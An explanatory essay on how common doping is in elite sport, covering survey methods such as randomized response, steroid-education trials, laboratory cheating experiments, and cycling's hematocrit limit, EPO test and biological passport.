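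A survey that questions each athlete once cannot separate these explanations. The wording can also prejudge the answer. In *Attitudes and behavior related to performance-enhancing substance use*, a survey of elite Saudi footballers, players chose from seven statements about their own experience with banned drugs. A player who had not used them but sometimes thought about it could only say that he did so "because other athletes are using them". The list had no option for a player tempted for another reason, such as an injury or a contract. To learn which way the influence runs, researchers would have to follow athletes from before they doped, or change what athletes believe about their rivals and see whether their own behavior changes.

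Many athletes think that only a minority of competitors dope. Just over half of the Saudi players believed that fewer than a quarter of footballers did. In *Doping in Paralympic sport*, athletes and coaches estimated that about 20% did in their own sport. Testers find prohibited substances in about 1% of samples, but the athletes' higher estimates could still be right, because tests miss most doping.

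### How randomized response works

An athlete who admits doping risks his career, so researchers use methods that hide what any one person admitted. The statistician Stanley Warner introduced the idea in 1965. In his version, each person privately rolls a die to determine which of two opposite statements to respond to, such as "I have doped" and "I have never doped". The researcher sees only the response, "true" or "not true", and not which statement it refers to. Because he knows the odds of each statement being chosen, he can estimate the share of the whole group that doped.

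*Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses birthdays. An athlete thinks of someone whose birthday he knows. If it falls on the 1st to the 10th of a month, he answers question A, whether that person was born between January and June. Otherwise, he answers question B, whether he has knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months.

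Suppose 300 athletes take part and 130 say yes. The calculation has three steps:

1. About a third of birthdays fall in the first ten days of a month, so about 100 athletes answered question A. Half of all people are born between January and June, so about 50 of them said yes.
2. The other 200 athletes answered question B. They must account for the remaining 80 yeses.
3. So 80 of 200 athletes, or 40%, admitted doping.

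A yes does not reveal that an athlete has doped, because he may have been answering the birthday question about a cousin born on 4 March. This protection makes the result less precise. If chance had produced 60 yeses to the birthday question instead of 50, the true rate behind the same 130 yeses would be 35%.

The method also depends on athletes following the instructions, because careless answers pull the estimate toward 50%. If all 300 tapped yes or no at random, about 150 would say yes. Subtracting 50 and dividing the remaining 100 by 200 would give an estimate that half of the athletes had doped, even if none had.

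### The 2011 surveys

In 2011 WADA invited researchers to develop a way to measure doping through surveys. The group, which included Rolf Ulrich of the University of Tübingen and Harrison Pope of Harvard Medical School, used the birthday method to survey 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), published after years of delay, estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. According to the University of Tübingen, 0.5% and 3.6% of the biological tests at the two events, respectively, were positive.

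The group had also tried a second method, which Andrea Petróczi had helped to invent. Athletes read five statements, four about the birthday of a person they had in mind and one about their own doping, and reported only how many were true. Someone who answered "3" might have doped, or three of the birthday statements might have been true. Each birthday statement is true about half the time, so a group with no dopers would average two. If 40% of the group doped, the average would rise by about 0.4.

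The averages were 1.80 at the World Championships and 1.95 at the Pan-Arab Games. Both are below two, so the first calculations gave a negative doping rate. Athletes must have reported too few true statements, and the rest of the dispute is about why they did so.

Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, assumed that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked one of the lower answers at random because a low number looked safe. They estimated doping at 21.2% at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. Ulrich and colleagues replied that athletes might have lost count, since they had to count the true statements in their heads and could not tick them off. In their model, they assumed that each true statement had some chance of going uncounted.

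| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Birthday method, published estimate | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Birthday method, allowing for various kinds of wrong answer | at least 30% | at least 45% |
| Counting method, Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting method, Ulrich and colleagues | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% |

Both models were fitted to the same survey answers. The model by Petróczi and colleagues fits the World Championships data better, and the one by Ulrich and colleagues fits the Pan-Arab data better. But a good fit is weak evidence that a model's estimate is correct. Ulrich and colleagues considered a hypothetical population in which 55% had doped and a quarter of true statements went uncounted. When they applied the Petróczi model to it, the model fitted well but estimated that only 11.2% had doped.

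A better check is a control question that asked athletes at the Pan-Arab Games whether they had taken herbal, mineral or vitamin supplements in the past year. The birthday method put the share at about 70%, close to what other studies of elite athletes have found, while the counting method, as Petróczi and colleagues analyzed it, put it at 8.6%. They suggest that athletes misunderstood the question. But they also report that about 37% of 653 doping-control forms listed supplements taken in the few days before the drug test, so 8.6% for a whole year can hardly be right. The 10.6% figure for doping at the Games comes from the same counting method, so it deserves little confidence.

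The birthday method has problems too. Petróczi and colleagues point out that many births in parts of Africa and Asia go unrecorded, and that officials often record January 1 instead. An athlete who thought of someone with that birthday would always get question A and always answer yes. This could inflate the estimate, but the effect would have to be very large. About 22% of athletes at the World Championships would have had to think of a January 1 birthday to turn a true rate of 21.2% into 43.6%, and about 41% at the Pan-Arab Games to turn 10.6% into 57.1%. Random answers alone cannot explain the Pan-Arab figure, because they never push an estimate above 50%.

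A study of British club athletes that Petróczi and colleagues describe is more worrying. The birthday method put past-year doping at 55.4%, and the counting method put it at 12.8%. The athletes also reported how many dopers they knew, which gave an estimate of 3.9%. It is hard to believe that doping was more common among club athletes than among world championship athletes, so the birthday method probably overestimates doping at least some of the time.

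The evidence is better for the World Championships than for the Pan-Arab Games. The lower estimate for the World Championships, 21.2%, is close to a blood-based estimate of 18% for endurance athletes at the same event, though blood values reveal only blood doping. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the field seems a reasonable range for how many had doped. Even the low end is about 40 times the share of positive tests.

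### Asking athletes directly

Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024), in *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, asked American athletes directly about their drug use. In 2020 they emailed an anonymous questionnaire to all 2,616 athletes in the national testing program and got 1,398 usable responses. Nearly half of the respondents had competed at the Olympics or Paralympics. The researchers asked about each category of prohibited drug separately and told athletes not to count anything for which they had a medical exemption.

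Between 6.5% and 9.2% of the athletes reported using something prohibited in the past year, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. The most common substance was cannabis in competition, at 4.2%. Only 2.9% reported drugs or methods from the categories that include steroids, EPO and blood manipulation, which people rarely use except to dope. The 2.9% is more relevant to the doping race, since few athletes probably used cannabis to keep up with their rivals. Davoren and colleagues concluded that most elite American athletes are not doping.

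Athletes probably doped more than they admitted. Of the 1.2% who reported steroids or similar drugs somewhere in the questionnaire, only about one in twelve did so both times the subject came up. Two of the researchers worked for USADA, which also told athletes that the survey was coming, though a separate team ran it and promised not to share individual answers. Petróczi and colleagues cite a German study in which researchers randomly assigned elite athletes to a direct question or an indirect method. The estimated doping rate was 0.2% with the direct question and 6.8% with the indirect method, while 7% admitted using illegal drugs either way. Athletes seem to have been more afraid to admit doping than illegal drug use.

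*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, June 2026) combined 34 studies that used indirect methods, with about 46,000 participants. An estimated 22.6% of competitive athletes in the studies covering several sports had doped at some point in their lives, and 14.1% had doped in the past year. The lifetime figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.3% to 33.1%.

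This is the broadest estimate available, but it covers more than elite sport. The competitive athletes range from schoolboys to Olympians, and most of the studies come from Europe, especially Germany. The average includes both the high and the low estimates from the 2011 events. More than half of the studies did not check whether participants had followed the instructions, and in those that did, an average of 29% had not. Where a study could show only that some people were evading the question, Sagoe and colleagues assumed that half of those people doped. Petróczi and Cruyff worked on both this analysis and the low estimates for 2011, so the two are not fully independent.

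### Does everyone dope?

In the simplest model, two equal athletes either both dope or both stay clean, but none of these surveys found a field in which everyone doped. Even the highest estimate, from the Pan-Arab Games, implies that more than two in five athletes there were clean.

An average across sports could hide some in which everyone dopes. If all the athletes in two sports doped and nobody did in eight others of the same size, a survey of all ten would report 20%. Surveys of single sports would reveal this, but none has found almost everyone doping. The highest figure that Petróczi and colleagues list is 58%, for competitive bodybuilders. A survey of about 3,000 triathletes, cited in *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models*, put past-year doping at 13.0%. These surveys still mix athletes who could win with athletes who could not, and nobody has published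 a survey of only likely winners, such as the finalists in one event.

Other models, such as the winner-take-all model, allow for fields in which only some athletes dope. Athletes also differ in how much harm they expect, how they feel about cheating, and how likely testers are to catch them. The surveys cannot separate these explanations, but they do show that thousands of athletes race against dopers without doping. This rules out a strong version of the claim about rivals, in which any athlete who faces doped competitors must dope too.

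The survey results do not contradict what the US Postal riders said about cycling around 1998. All the surveys described here that estimated how many athletes doped took place after WADA began its work, and none covered the Tour de France in the years before there was a test for EPO. A model in which everybody dopes could be roughly right for the leading cycling teams of the 1990s and wrong for athletics in 2011.

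The disagreement over the true rate also matters to athletes who would stay clean if they trusted their rivals. In the earlier example of two equal athletes who dislike winning unfairly, an athlete who believes that 14.1% of his rivals dope, as in the 2026 analysis, stays clean if he counts the harm to his health as more than about 10. If he believes the Pan-Arab figure of 57.1%, the harm has to be more than about 25. The payoffs are invented, but with others a higher believed rate would still raise the threshold. A low published rate would therefore reassure an athlete who had heard, as Zabriskie had, that everyone dopes, while a high one could persuade an athlete to start doping if he had assumed that his rivals were mostly clean.

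## Controlled experiments: teaching the risks, and laboratory contests with cheating

Surveys show that athletes who dope tend to think others do too, but they don't show how athletes would act if their beliefs changed. To find out, researchers have to vary what people hear about a drug, or whether their rivals can cheat, and compare the results. Trials of warnings have mostly used teenagers, and experiments on cheating by rivals have mostly used students.

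### Short talks about steroids

Linn Goldberg, a physician in Portland, Oregon, began with a test on six high-school football teams, described in *Effect of an anabolic steroid education program on knowledge and attitudes* (Goldberg, Bosworth and colleagues, 1990). Two teams heard a lecture and received a four-page handout, two received only the handout, and two served as controls. Two weeks later, the players who had received the material knew more about the harm steroids do, but their attitudes toward using them did not differ from those of the controls. Only 1.1% of the players said they were using steroids, though 39% said they could get them.

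Goldberg, Bents and colleagues (1991) then compared a talk that covered only the risks of steroids with one that also covered the possible benefits. Players who heard the balanced talk became more likely to believe in five of the ten harms it covered. The risk-only talk did not change players' minds about any of them.

A speaker who admits that steroids build muscle may be easier to believe about the dangers. According to *The Effectiveness of a New School-Based Media Literacy Intervention*, critics say that many fear-based programs exaggerate the risks and ignore users who look and feel healthy. Goldberg's group later wrote that the risk-only talk had even made players more interested in steroids, but they cite a one-page comment in the same journal, so this claim deserves less weight than the trial.

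*Efficient Ways to Combat Doping in a Sports Education Context!?*, a systematic review of prevention programs for young people, reports that these talks lasted 20 minutes and that each trial had about 190 players. If about 1% of the players used steroids, each trial included roughly two users, far too few to show whether a talk reduces use. The trials are better evidence that players can learn about a drug's harms without changing their attitude to taking it.

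### A season of lessons with the team

Goldberg's group next built a much larger program, Adolescents Training and Learning to Avoid Steroids (ATLAS). *Effects of a Multidimensional Anabolic Steroid Prevention Intervention* (Goldberg, Elliot and colleagues, 1996) describes its first season. The researchers matched 34 Portland-area high schools in pairs by size, family income, football record and similar measures, then randomly assigned one school in each pair to the program. Three program schools withdrew before the lessons began, and the researchers moved one control school into the program, leaving 15 program schools and 16 controls.

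In the first season, players in the program attended seven classes and seven weight-room sessions. Teammates chosen by the coach taught about 60% of the classroom material. Players learned what steroids do and how to eat and train for strength without drugs, and they practiced turning down an offer of steroids. They also searched bodybuilding magazines for ads selling hair replacement and breast reduction surgery, which treat side effects of steroids, and made their own ads against the drugs.

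Control players got a pamphlet about fair play and the harms of steroids, so both groups received a warning. The trial compares that pamphlet with a program that taught much more about harm and also did several other things.

Goldberg, MacKinnon and colleagues (2000), in *The Adolescents Training and Learning to Avoid Steroids Program*, combined 3,207 players from three seasons. The first four rows of the table show how much average scores changed from before the season, as a percentage of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely players' scores varied.

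| | Control schools | ATLAS schools |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of steroid effects, end of season | −8.5% | +29.8% |
| Knowledge of steroid effects, one year | +5.6% | +30.9% |
| Intention to use steroids, end of season | +11.0% | +7.5% |
| Intention to use steroids, one year | +6.5% | +0.4% |
| New steroid users, end of season | 18 | 7 |
| New steroid users, one year (first two seasons' players) | 19 | 9 |

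The program schools did better on knowledge, intentions and use, but by very different amounts. At the end of the season, the gap in knowledge was about 11 times the gap in intentions. Intentions rose in both groups, and the program only slowed the rise. The difference in intentions was about 0.04 of a point, on a scale where the average player had scored about 1.6 before the season. Most players never intended to take steroids, so their scores had little room to fall.

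The difference in actual use looks larger. Of the players who stayed to the end of the season, 1.3% in the control schools and 0.6% in the program schools had started using steroids. The researchers found this difference statistically significant using a test that treated each player as a separate case and looked only for a benefit. But they had assigned whole schools to the program or the control group, and when they analyzed the results by school, the difference was no longer significant (p < 0.12; the usual threshold is 0.05). After a year it was not significant by either method.

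Players also reported their own use on questionnaires marked with code numbers, which let the research staff identify them. The program convinced players that their coaches would not tolerate steroids, which may have made users in those schools less willing to admit their use. The trial therefore suggests, but does not prove, that ATLAS reduced steroid use. In a note printed with the 2000 article, the journal's editor wrote that she had become less eager for the intervention but was still eager for the follow-up.

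### What the information did, and what the rest did

Each part of ATLAS could affect a player's decision in a different way. Lessons about the risks lead him to expect more harm from steroids, but in the models this changes his decision only if the expected harm comes to exceed the expected gain. Lessons in weight training and diet can reduce the gain he expects by convincing him that he can get strong without steroids. Practice in refusing drugs helps a player who doesn't want them but finds it hard to say no to a teammate.

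The program changed players' views on all of these. By the end of the season, players' confidence in their own strength training rose by 0.22 standard deviations in the program schools and fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the control schools. Players in the program also trusted their teammates much more as a source of information. Players' confidence that they could turn down drugs fell slightly in the program schools and by about 0.11 standard deviations in the control schools.

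Goldberg and colleagues called in 1996 for trials that would leave out parts of the program to see which ones mattered. Halliburton and Fritz (2017), in *Health beliefs as a key determinant of intent to use anabolic-androgenic steroids*, tried to separate the parts statistically, using data from 1,068 ATLAS players who also attended refresher sessions for two years. They used mediation analysis, which tests whether a program changed some belief or skill and whether that change predicts the outcome. Knowledge of steroid effects helped explain the program's results, as did believing that the effects were serious and could happen to oneself, having reasons not to use steroids, distrusting advertisements, and being able to refuse an offer.

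This suggests that information contributed to the effect, which was not evident from the 1990 talks. The two findings are compatible if knowledge matters more once a player believes that the harm could happen to him and has another way to get stronger. But the researchers did not randomly assign beliefs, so cautious players may have both learned more and been less inclined to use steroids.

*Intervention and prevention of steroid use in adolescents* (1996) gives another reason for doubt. Athletes with a stronger intention to use steroids understood the drugs' effects about as well as the others did and had similar ideas of how common steroid use was. But they drank more alcohol and smoked more marijuana, which suggests a general willingness to take risks more than ignorance or fear of rivals.

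ATLAS was not designed to reassure players about their opponents. Players estimated on a questionnaire how many of every 100 football players at their own school had ever used steroids, and the program did not reliably change their estimates over the three seasons. In the first season, it also did not change how strongly players wanted to win at all costs. If ATLAS did reduce steroid use, it probably did so without changing the competitive pressure to dope.

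High-school players are also easier to persuade than professionals because they have no salary or contract to lose, and most were not close to using steroids. Perhaps more important, ATLAS worked through the coach and respected teammates. At US Postal, the director and the team doctor were promoting EPO, so other people would have had to teach such a program.

The systematic review lists later programs for other groups. ATHENA, a program for girls, taught nutrition, exercise, the effects of drugs and how to read media images in eight weekly sessions, and its researchers randomly assigned the participants. An Italian program gave a two-hour seminar to 20,800 adolescents who were not athletes. It compared their answers before and after the seminar, with no control group, so any change could have come from having just heard the right answers.

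In one trial cited in the media-literacy paper, young athletes viewed performance enhancement more favorably after ethics lessons, though such lessons might seem promising for athletes who dislike winning unfairly.

### Contests in which the rival may cheat

Laboratory experiments can vary what a competitor believes about his rival more easily than a trial in schools can. Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval (2021), in *The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating*, did so with 356 people in Lyon, mostly students. Each player rolled a die 24 times in a sealed cup, where nobody else could see it, and typed the resulting color into a computer. Red, yellow and blue were equally likely and worth two, one and zero points. An honest player would average one point a roll, so the researchers could measure how much a group lied without identifying individual liars.

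Some players earned €0.18 for every point. Others played a two-person tournament, in which the player with more points earned €0.36 a point and the other earned nothing. In another version of the tournament, a computer rolled and reported one player's die, so only the other player could lie, and both knew this. The researchers also varied whether players saw their partner's reports after every roll or only at the end.

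| Average points reported per roll (honest average: 1) | Partner's reports shown at the end | Shown after every roll |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the point | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Tournament, both can lie | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Tournament, rival cannot lie | 1.32 | 1.32 |

People lied most in a tournament against a rival who could also lie. When the rival could not lie, players claimed about two-fifths fewer excess points and lied roughly as much as players who were not competing. When both could lie and saw the results only at the end, 27% of players claimed the maximum score of 48, compared with 7% of those whose rival could not lie.

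We would expect this if some players cheat because they fear that their rival will, as in an assurance game. But it also fits self-interest. An honest die gives about 24 points on average and rarely more than 31. A player who claims 32 points against a rival who cannot lie will almost always win, so he gains little by claiming more, whereas against a possible liar he might need 40. And three-fifths of the excess remained even when players knew that their rival could not lie, so that assurance alone did not stop the cheating.

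Seeing a partner's reports after every roll increased lying among players paid by the point but not in the tournament. In a follow-up experiment, Benistant and colleagues asked players to estimate how much others lied, and those paid by the point underestimated it more than those in a tournament. Competitors seem to expect cheating already, so evidence of it surprises them less. If athletes are similar, news that a rival has tested positive may spread doping less than it would among people who assumed everyone was honest.

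Other experiments do not show that a rival's cheating matters as much. *Lying in Competitive Environments* (Dato, Feess and Nieken, 2022) describes a study by Dannenberg and Khachatryan that also compared contests in which one or both players could lie and found no significant difference. In an earlier experiment, Dato and others had two players report in turn and varied what the second knew about the first's lying. The second player lied about as often whether or not the first might have lied, both online and in the laboratory. In *Unethical Behavior and Group Identity in Contests* (2019), players competed at a task that took effort, and their beliefs about how much others misreported did not affect their own misreporting.

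One experiment on sabotage does support the idea that fear of rivals matters. Dato and others let players in a tournament damage each other's results. Men expected more sabotage from their opponents than women did, and committed more themselves. When players received even a rough signal of how much sabotage they might suffer, men and women expected similar amounts and committed similar amounts. This suggests that players' beliefs about their rivals affected how much they sabotaged them.

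The 2022 experiment by Dato and colleagues tested whether competition makes people lie even when the money at stake is the same. Players privately saw the result of a lottery and reported it as high or low. In a contest with another player, 57.4% reported a high result. With no competitor, but with the same gain to the player and the same loss to a bystander, 49.6% did. The researchers attribute the difference to a desire to win for its own sake. In the models, that desire acts like a larger prize, so it raises the harm an athlete will accept.

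Athletes also choose to compete, while most experiments assign people to a contest. Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, paid people according to the performance they reported. Competition made people more dishonest when they were randomly assigned to it, but when people could choose, the more dishonest were more likely to enter the tournament. A sport may therefore have a higher share of cheats than the general population even before competition pushes anyone to dope.

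None of these players risked their health, and those in Lyon earned about €13 on average, including a €5 fee for turning up. Lying about a die had no downside except perhaps a bad conscience. The experiments can therefore show whether cheating spreads between rivals, but not whether people would keep damaging their own bodies once they understood the danger.

### Making the manager share the fine

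*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) studied whether cheating would fall if people like the US Postal director and doctor had to share the athlete's penalty. The study received money from the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping research fund.

In their model, two teams compete for shares of a prize. Each team has a contestant, who bears the cost of effort and keeps two-thirds of the winnings, and a manager, who keeps the other third. Both say whether they want the team to cheat, and a random draw determines whose choice is followed. Cheating doubles the effect of the contestant's effort. The contestants learn which teams have cheated and then choose how hard to work. An audit catches a cheating team a quarter of the time.

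In the laboratory version, the prize was 90 units. If the contestants work as hard as the theory predicts, cheating raises a team's winnings by 15 units, of which the manager gets 5, whether or not the other team cheats. If the contestant pays the whole fine, the manager always gains by cheating. If the manager pays a third of the fine, he gains only if the fine is small enough. A fine of 65 costs him 5.4 on average, which is more than he gains from cheating, but a fine of 55 costs him only 4.6.

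The contestant has less reason to stay clean when someone else pays part of the fine. After the cost of effort, he gains 11.7 by cheating against a clean team and 8.3 against a cheating one. A fine of 65 costs him 16.3 on average if he pays all of it, so he stays clean. If he pays two-thirds, it costs him 10.8 on average, so cheating is worthwhile if he is confident enough that the other team is clean. This is the opposite of an assurance game, because a clean rival makes cheating more attractive.

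Sharing the fine should therefore reduce cheating when the fine is large enough to stop the manager. Sharing a smaller fine should increase cheating, because it tempts the contestant without stopping the manager.

Wu and Bayer tested this at the University of Adelaide with 248 people, who played 20 rounds in fixed teams against the same opponents.

| Fine and who pays | Predicted cheating | Observed cheating | Managers who wanted to cheat | Contestants who wanted to cheat |
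|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65, contestant pays all | 50% | 61% | 80% | 42% |
| 65, shared | 25% | 53% | 56% | 50% |
| 55, contestant pays all | 50% | 62% | 80% | 45% |
| 55, shared | 75% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

With the high fine, sharing reduced cheating from 61% to 53%, a much smaller drop than the theory predicts. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, the estimated difference was 11 percentage points, but the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.073). Each arrangement had only 14 to 17 groups of four people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect or produced a wrong estimate of its size. Wu and Bayer found stronger evidence that teams in which neither member wanted to cheat became more common in those later rounds.

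The predicted increase under the low fine did not happen. Wu and Bayer then tried a fine of 40. In theory, sharing this fine within the team should have raised cheating from 50% to 100%. Cheating was 58% when the contestant paid alone and 63% when the team shared the fine, which was not a significant difference. Managers wanted to cheat less often whenever they had to pay something, even if cheating was still profitable. They may have disliked the chance of a loss, or felt more responsible once they could be fined. Wu and Bayer conclude that officials can extend liability to managers without first working out whether the fines are high enough.

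That conclusion is reasonable for small laboratory fines, where 65 units were worth A$6.50, but a sport would face other problems. In the experiment, the manager pays whenever an audit catches his team, even if he wanted it to stay clean. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, a coach or doctor can be punished for supplying drugs only if officials prove that he did it. Automatic penalties would reach people like Bruyneel and del Moral without that proof. They would also punish some coaches whose athletes had doped in secret, and give coaches a stronger reason to help doped athletes beat the tests, as US Postal staff did with saline. The experiment leaves out this last effect because it fixes the chance of getting caught at a quarter.

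## Results before and after testing became stricter

In Wu and Bayer's experiment, the chance that an audit would catch a cheating team stayed the same throughout, but in real sport the chance of catching doping has changed a good deal. Records from before and after each change give some idea of what testing can do.

### Cycling limits the hematocrit

The Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), which governs world cycling, banned EPO in 1991 but had no test for it until 2001. In 2014 it set up an independent commission to investigate doping in the sport. Marty, Nicholson and Haas (2015), in *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale*, give the commission's findings from 174 interviews and UCI files. They cite a 1994 report that 60–80% of Italian professionals used EPO, and some riders told them that over 90% of the whole field did. A German inquiry reported that Bjarne Riis,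 who won the 1996 Tour de France, had a hematocrit of 60–64%.

Saugy and Leuenberger (2020), in *Antidoping*, describe how the UCI came to limit riders' hematocrit. In June 1996, Saugy's colleagues in Switzerland took blood from 80 riders at the Tour de Suisse and concluded that no blood value, however abnormal, would prove EPO use to a disciplinary panel. So in 1997 the UCI instead made a health rule that limited hematocrit to 50% for men and 47% for women.

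About one healthy man in 20 has a natural hematocrit above 50%, and about one in 100 is above 53%. A high reading was so weak as proof of cheating that the UCI gave certificates to the few riders who could show that theirs was natural. Accounts differ on who wanted a 53% limit. The commission heard that the UCI did and that the riders asked for 50%, while Saugy and Leuenberger recall some teams arguing for 53%.

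The limit did not stop riders from using EPO. In 1999 the Swiss researchers tested all 146 riders at the Tour de Suisse and found that the hematocrits in some teams were bunched together, as they would be if the teams were managing them. More than half of the riders had high levels of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, which the body needs to make red cells. One former rider told the commission that riders took the rule as permission to use EPO up to the limit, and that anyone who had not used it before 1997 certainly started then. Malcovati, Pascutto and Cazzola (2003), in *Hematologic passport for athletes competing in endurance sports*, wrote that such fixed limits had "essentially failed to deter" blood doping.

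A limit on the dose can attract new users because it makes a drug safer as well as weaker. In the earlier example of two equal athletes, doping is worth 40, so an athlete who counts the harm as 45 stays clean. If a limit halves the gain to 20 and cuts the harm to 15, he will dope.

Hein Verbruggen, the UCI's president at the time, has defended the rule. *The Health Tests*, on verbruggen.ch, describes it as an interim measure until there was an EPO test, and says officials also used the results to decide whom to test for drugs. Marty and colleagues accept that the rule probably prevented deaths. They rely partly on old reports of about 18 to 20 dead cyclists, which the historian Bernat López could not trace to EPO. But a rider at 50% has thinner blood than one at 60%, so the rule very likely reduced the danger to riders who were already doping heavily.

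### A test for EPO

In 2000 French researchers published a method for finding manufactured EPO in urine. The manufactured hormone has a slightly different pattern of electric charge from the natural one, so a laboratory can separate the two. The International Olympic Committee used this urine test together with blood tests at the Sydney Games that year, and no athlete tested positive for EPO.

Cycling adopted the urine test for EPO in 2001. The test was slow, so officials first measured reticulocytes, young red cells newly released from the bone marrow. EPO raises their share of the blood, and a high reading prompted a urine test. This procedure produced cycling's first two EPO positives, at that year's Belgian spring races.

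Saugy and Leuenberger report that riders' typical percentage of reticulocytes, or young red blood cells, fell between 2001 and 2003, a change the test's designers had not wanted. By 2003, many riders had low or very low percentages. A body with more red cells than it needs makes fewer new ones, so the researchers suspect that riders had turned to blood transfusions along with small doses of EPO. A test for transfusions of another person's blood was ready for the 2004 Olympics, but there was still no test for transfusions of a rider's own blood.

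Marty and colleagues conclude that doping remained the norm in cycling until about 2007. The US Postal team doped throughout these years, and according to the commission, anti-doping bodies tested Armstrong around 200 times over his career. Riders feared the police most. So the EPO test seems to have changed what riders took, and in what amounts, more than it changed how many riders doped.

### The biological passport

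A fixed limit treats a man whose hematocrit is naturally 41% the same as one whose is 49%. The biological passport, which the UCI introduced in 2008, sets a separate range for each athlete. Officials start with the normal range for people like him and narrow it as his results come in.

*The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* defines the OFF-score, one of its two main measures, as the hemoglobin concentration in grams per liter minus 60 times the square root of the reticulocyte percentage. Hemoglobin is the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, and reticulocytes are new red cells. A rider with 150 grams per liter and 1% reticulocytes scores 90. If he later has 160 grams per liter and 0.25% reticulocytes, he scores 130. He has more red cells but is making few new ones, which suggests that the extra cells came from somewhere other than his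 normal production.

The software flags a result that has at most a 1% chance of arising naturally. Anti-doping bodies now collect more than 30,000 of these blood samples a year, so they could expect up to about 300 flags even if every athlete were clean. A flag is therefore only the start of a case. Strict liability does not apply, so the anti-doping body has to prove that doping, rather than illness or something else, explains the profile.

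In the passport's first three years, 26 riders tested positive for EPO or similar drugs, and in 20 of those cases officials had tested the rider because of an abnormal blood profile. Marty and colleagues compare this with only three riders convicted of blood doping before 2008, but the two counts do not seem to cover the same offences, since the first EPO positives date from 2001.

Many riders told the commission that the passport had made doping much harder. They had to take smaller doses to keep their blood values steady, and the gain from doping reportedly fell from 10–15% to 3–5%. These figures are estimates from interviews, and the higher ones are hard to reconcile with trials in which EPO had no detectable effect on road race performance. The estimates still matter because riders act on what they believe. Marty and colleagues write that riders now seem to have a choice about whether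 to dope, whereas those who wanted to compete in the big races used to have none.

The model of two equal athletes gives the same result. If testing limits a lone doper to a dose that wins 58% of the time instead of 90%, doping is worth 8 instead of 40, and an athlete who counts the harm as 10 stays clean. Testers could end the doping race without catching anyone, as long as the smaller dose is not also much less harmful. The hematocrit limit may have failed because it still allowed too much of the gain from doping.

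Other things changed besides the passport. In 2006 Spanish police broke up the Madrid blood-doping ring. The sponsor Phonak left after its rider Floyd Landis lost that year's Tour title for doping, and in July 2007 two German broadcasters stopped showing the Tour live after another positive test. The UCI began testing riders outside competition, chose more carefully whom to test, and moved its anti-doping work to a separate foundation. In 2008 the French anti-doping agency ran the tests at the Tour and caught several riders with a new test for CERA, a longer-lasting form of EPO. Any of these changes could have frightened riders or their teams away from doping.

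Race speeds also did not fall steadily as testing became stricter. The winner of the Tour de France averaged about 39 km/h in 1996, 40 in 1999, nearly 42 in 2005, 40 in 2010 and 42 in 2022. The return to 42 makes it harder to credit testing for the drop after 2005. Routes, weather and tactics differ from year to year, and riders in 2022 had faster bicycles and ate better during races, so neither a rise nor a fall in speed is good evidence about doping.

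By 2015 nobody could say how many riders still doped. One respected figure in the sport told the commission that 90% did, while another estimated about 20%. A common answer was that three or four teams were clean, three or four were doping, and the rest were uncertain. Most agreed that teams no longer organized the doping and that riders who doped relied on outside doctors. The commission also heard that riders declined more than 95% of the time to let researchers use their samples anonymously to develop new tests.

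### Estimating doping from blood

Researchers can estimate how many athletes in a group have doped without identifying any of them. *Prevalence of Blood Doping in Samples Collected from Elite Track and Field* (Sottas, Robinson and colleagues, 2011) gives an example. Among 200 clean male endurance athletes, about four should have more than 164 grams of hemoglobin per liter of blood. If 30 in a tested group of 200 do, that is about 26 more than expected, so roughly 13% of the group has probably doped.

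The method combines seven blood measurements into one score. It compares the spread of scores in a group with the spread expected if nobody doped and the spread expected if everyone took small doses of EPO. The closer the group's spread is to the one expected with EPO, the higher the estimate of doping.

They applied this to 7,289 samples that the athletics federation collected from 2,737 athletes between 2001 and 2009. The estimate was 14% overall, 18% for endurance events and 3% for other events. Estimates varied most by nationality, ranging from 1% to 48% across unnamed countries. In one country, 19 of 67 samples from women had a score that clean women almost never reach, compared with none of 84 in a group of similar athletes.

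These are shares of samples, and officials tested athletes with suspicious blood more often, so the share of athletes was probably lower. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, avoided this problem by using blood from every athlete at the 2011 and 2013 World Championships. They expected doping to fall after athletics adopted the passport in 2011.

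| Endurance athletes | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 15% |
| Women | 22% | 12% |
| Men | 15% | 17% |
| Country N | 74% | 9% |
| Country L | 0% | 27% |

The overall fall and the separate changes for women and men were all too small to distinguish from chance. The figures for a few countries changed a great deal, but each had at most a few dozen endurance athletes. The federation had also announced the 2011 tests in advance, so the first figure may already reflect some deterrence.

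Another reason for caution is that the Moscow anti-doping laboratory analyzed the 2013 samples, while a Swiss team analyzed those from 2011. Investigators later found that the Moscow laboratory had been hiding positive drug tests in those years. Faiss and colleagues noticed that the Moscow scores were consistently lower and corrected for it. The correction would not fix individual results that somebody had altered, though nobody has shown that this happened to the blood data.

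Unlike surveys, blood estimates don't depend on athletes telling the truth, but they require a baseline for clean blood. No researcher has a large group of elite athletes who are certainly clean, so Faiss and colleagues simulated one. They had to assume how many athletes had recently trained at altitude, which also changes the blood. The method also doesn't detect steroids.

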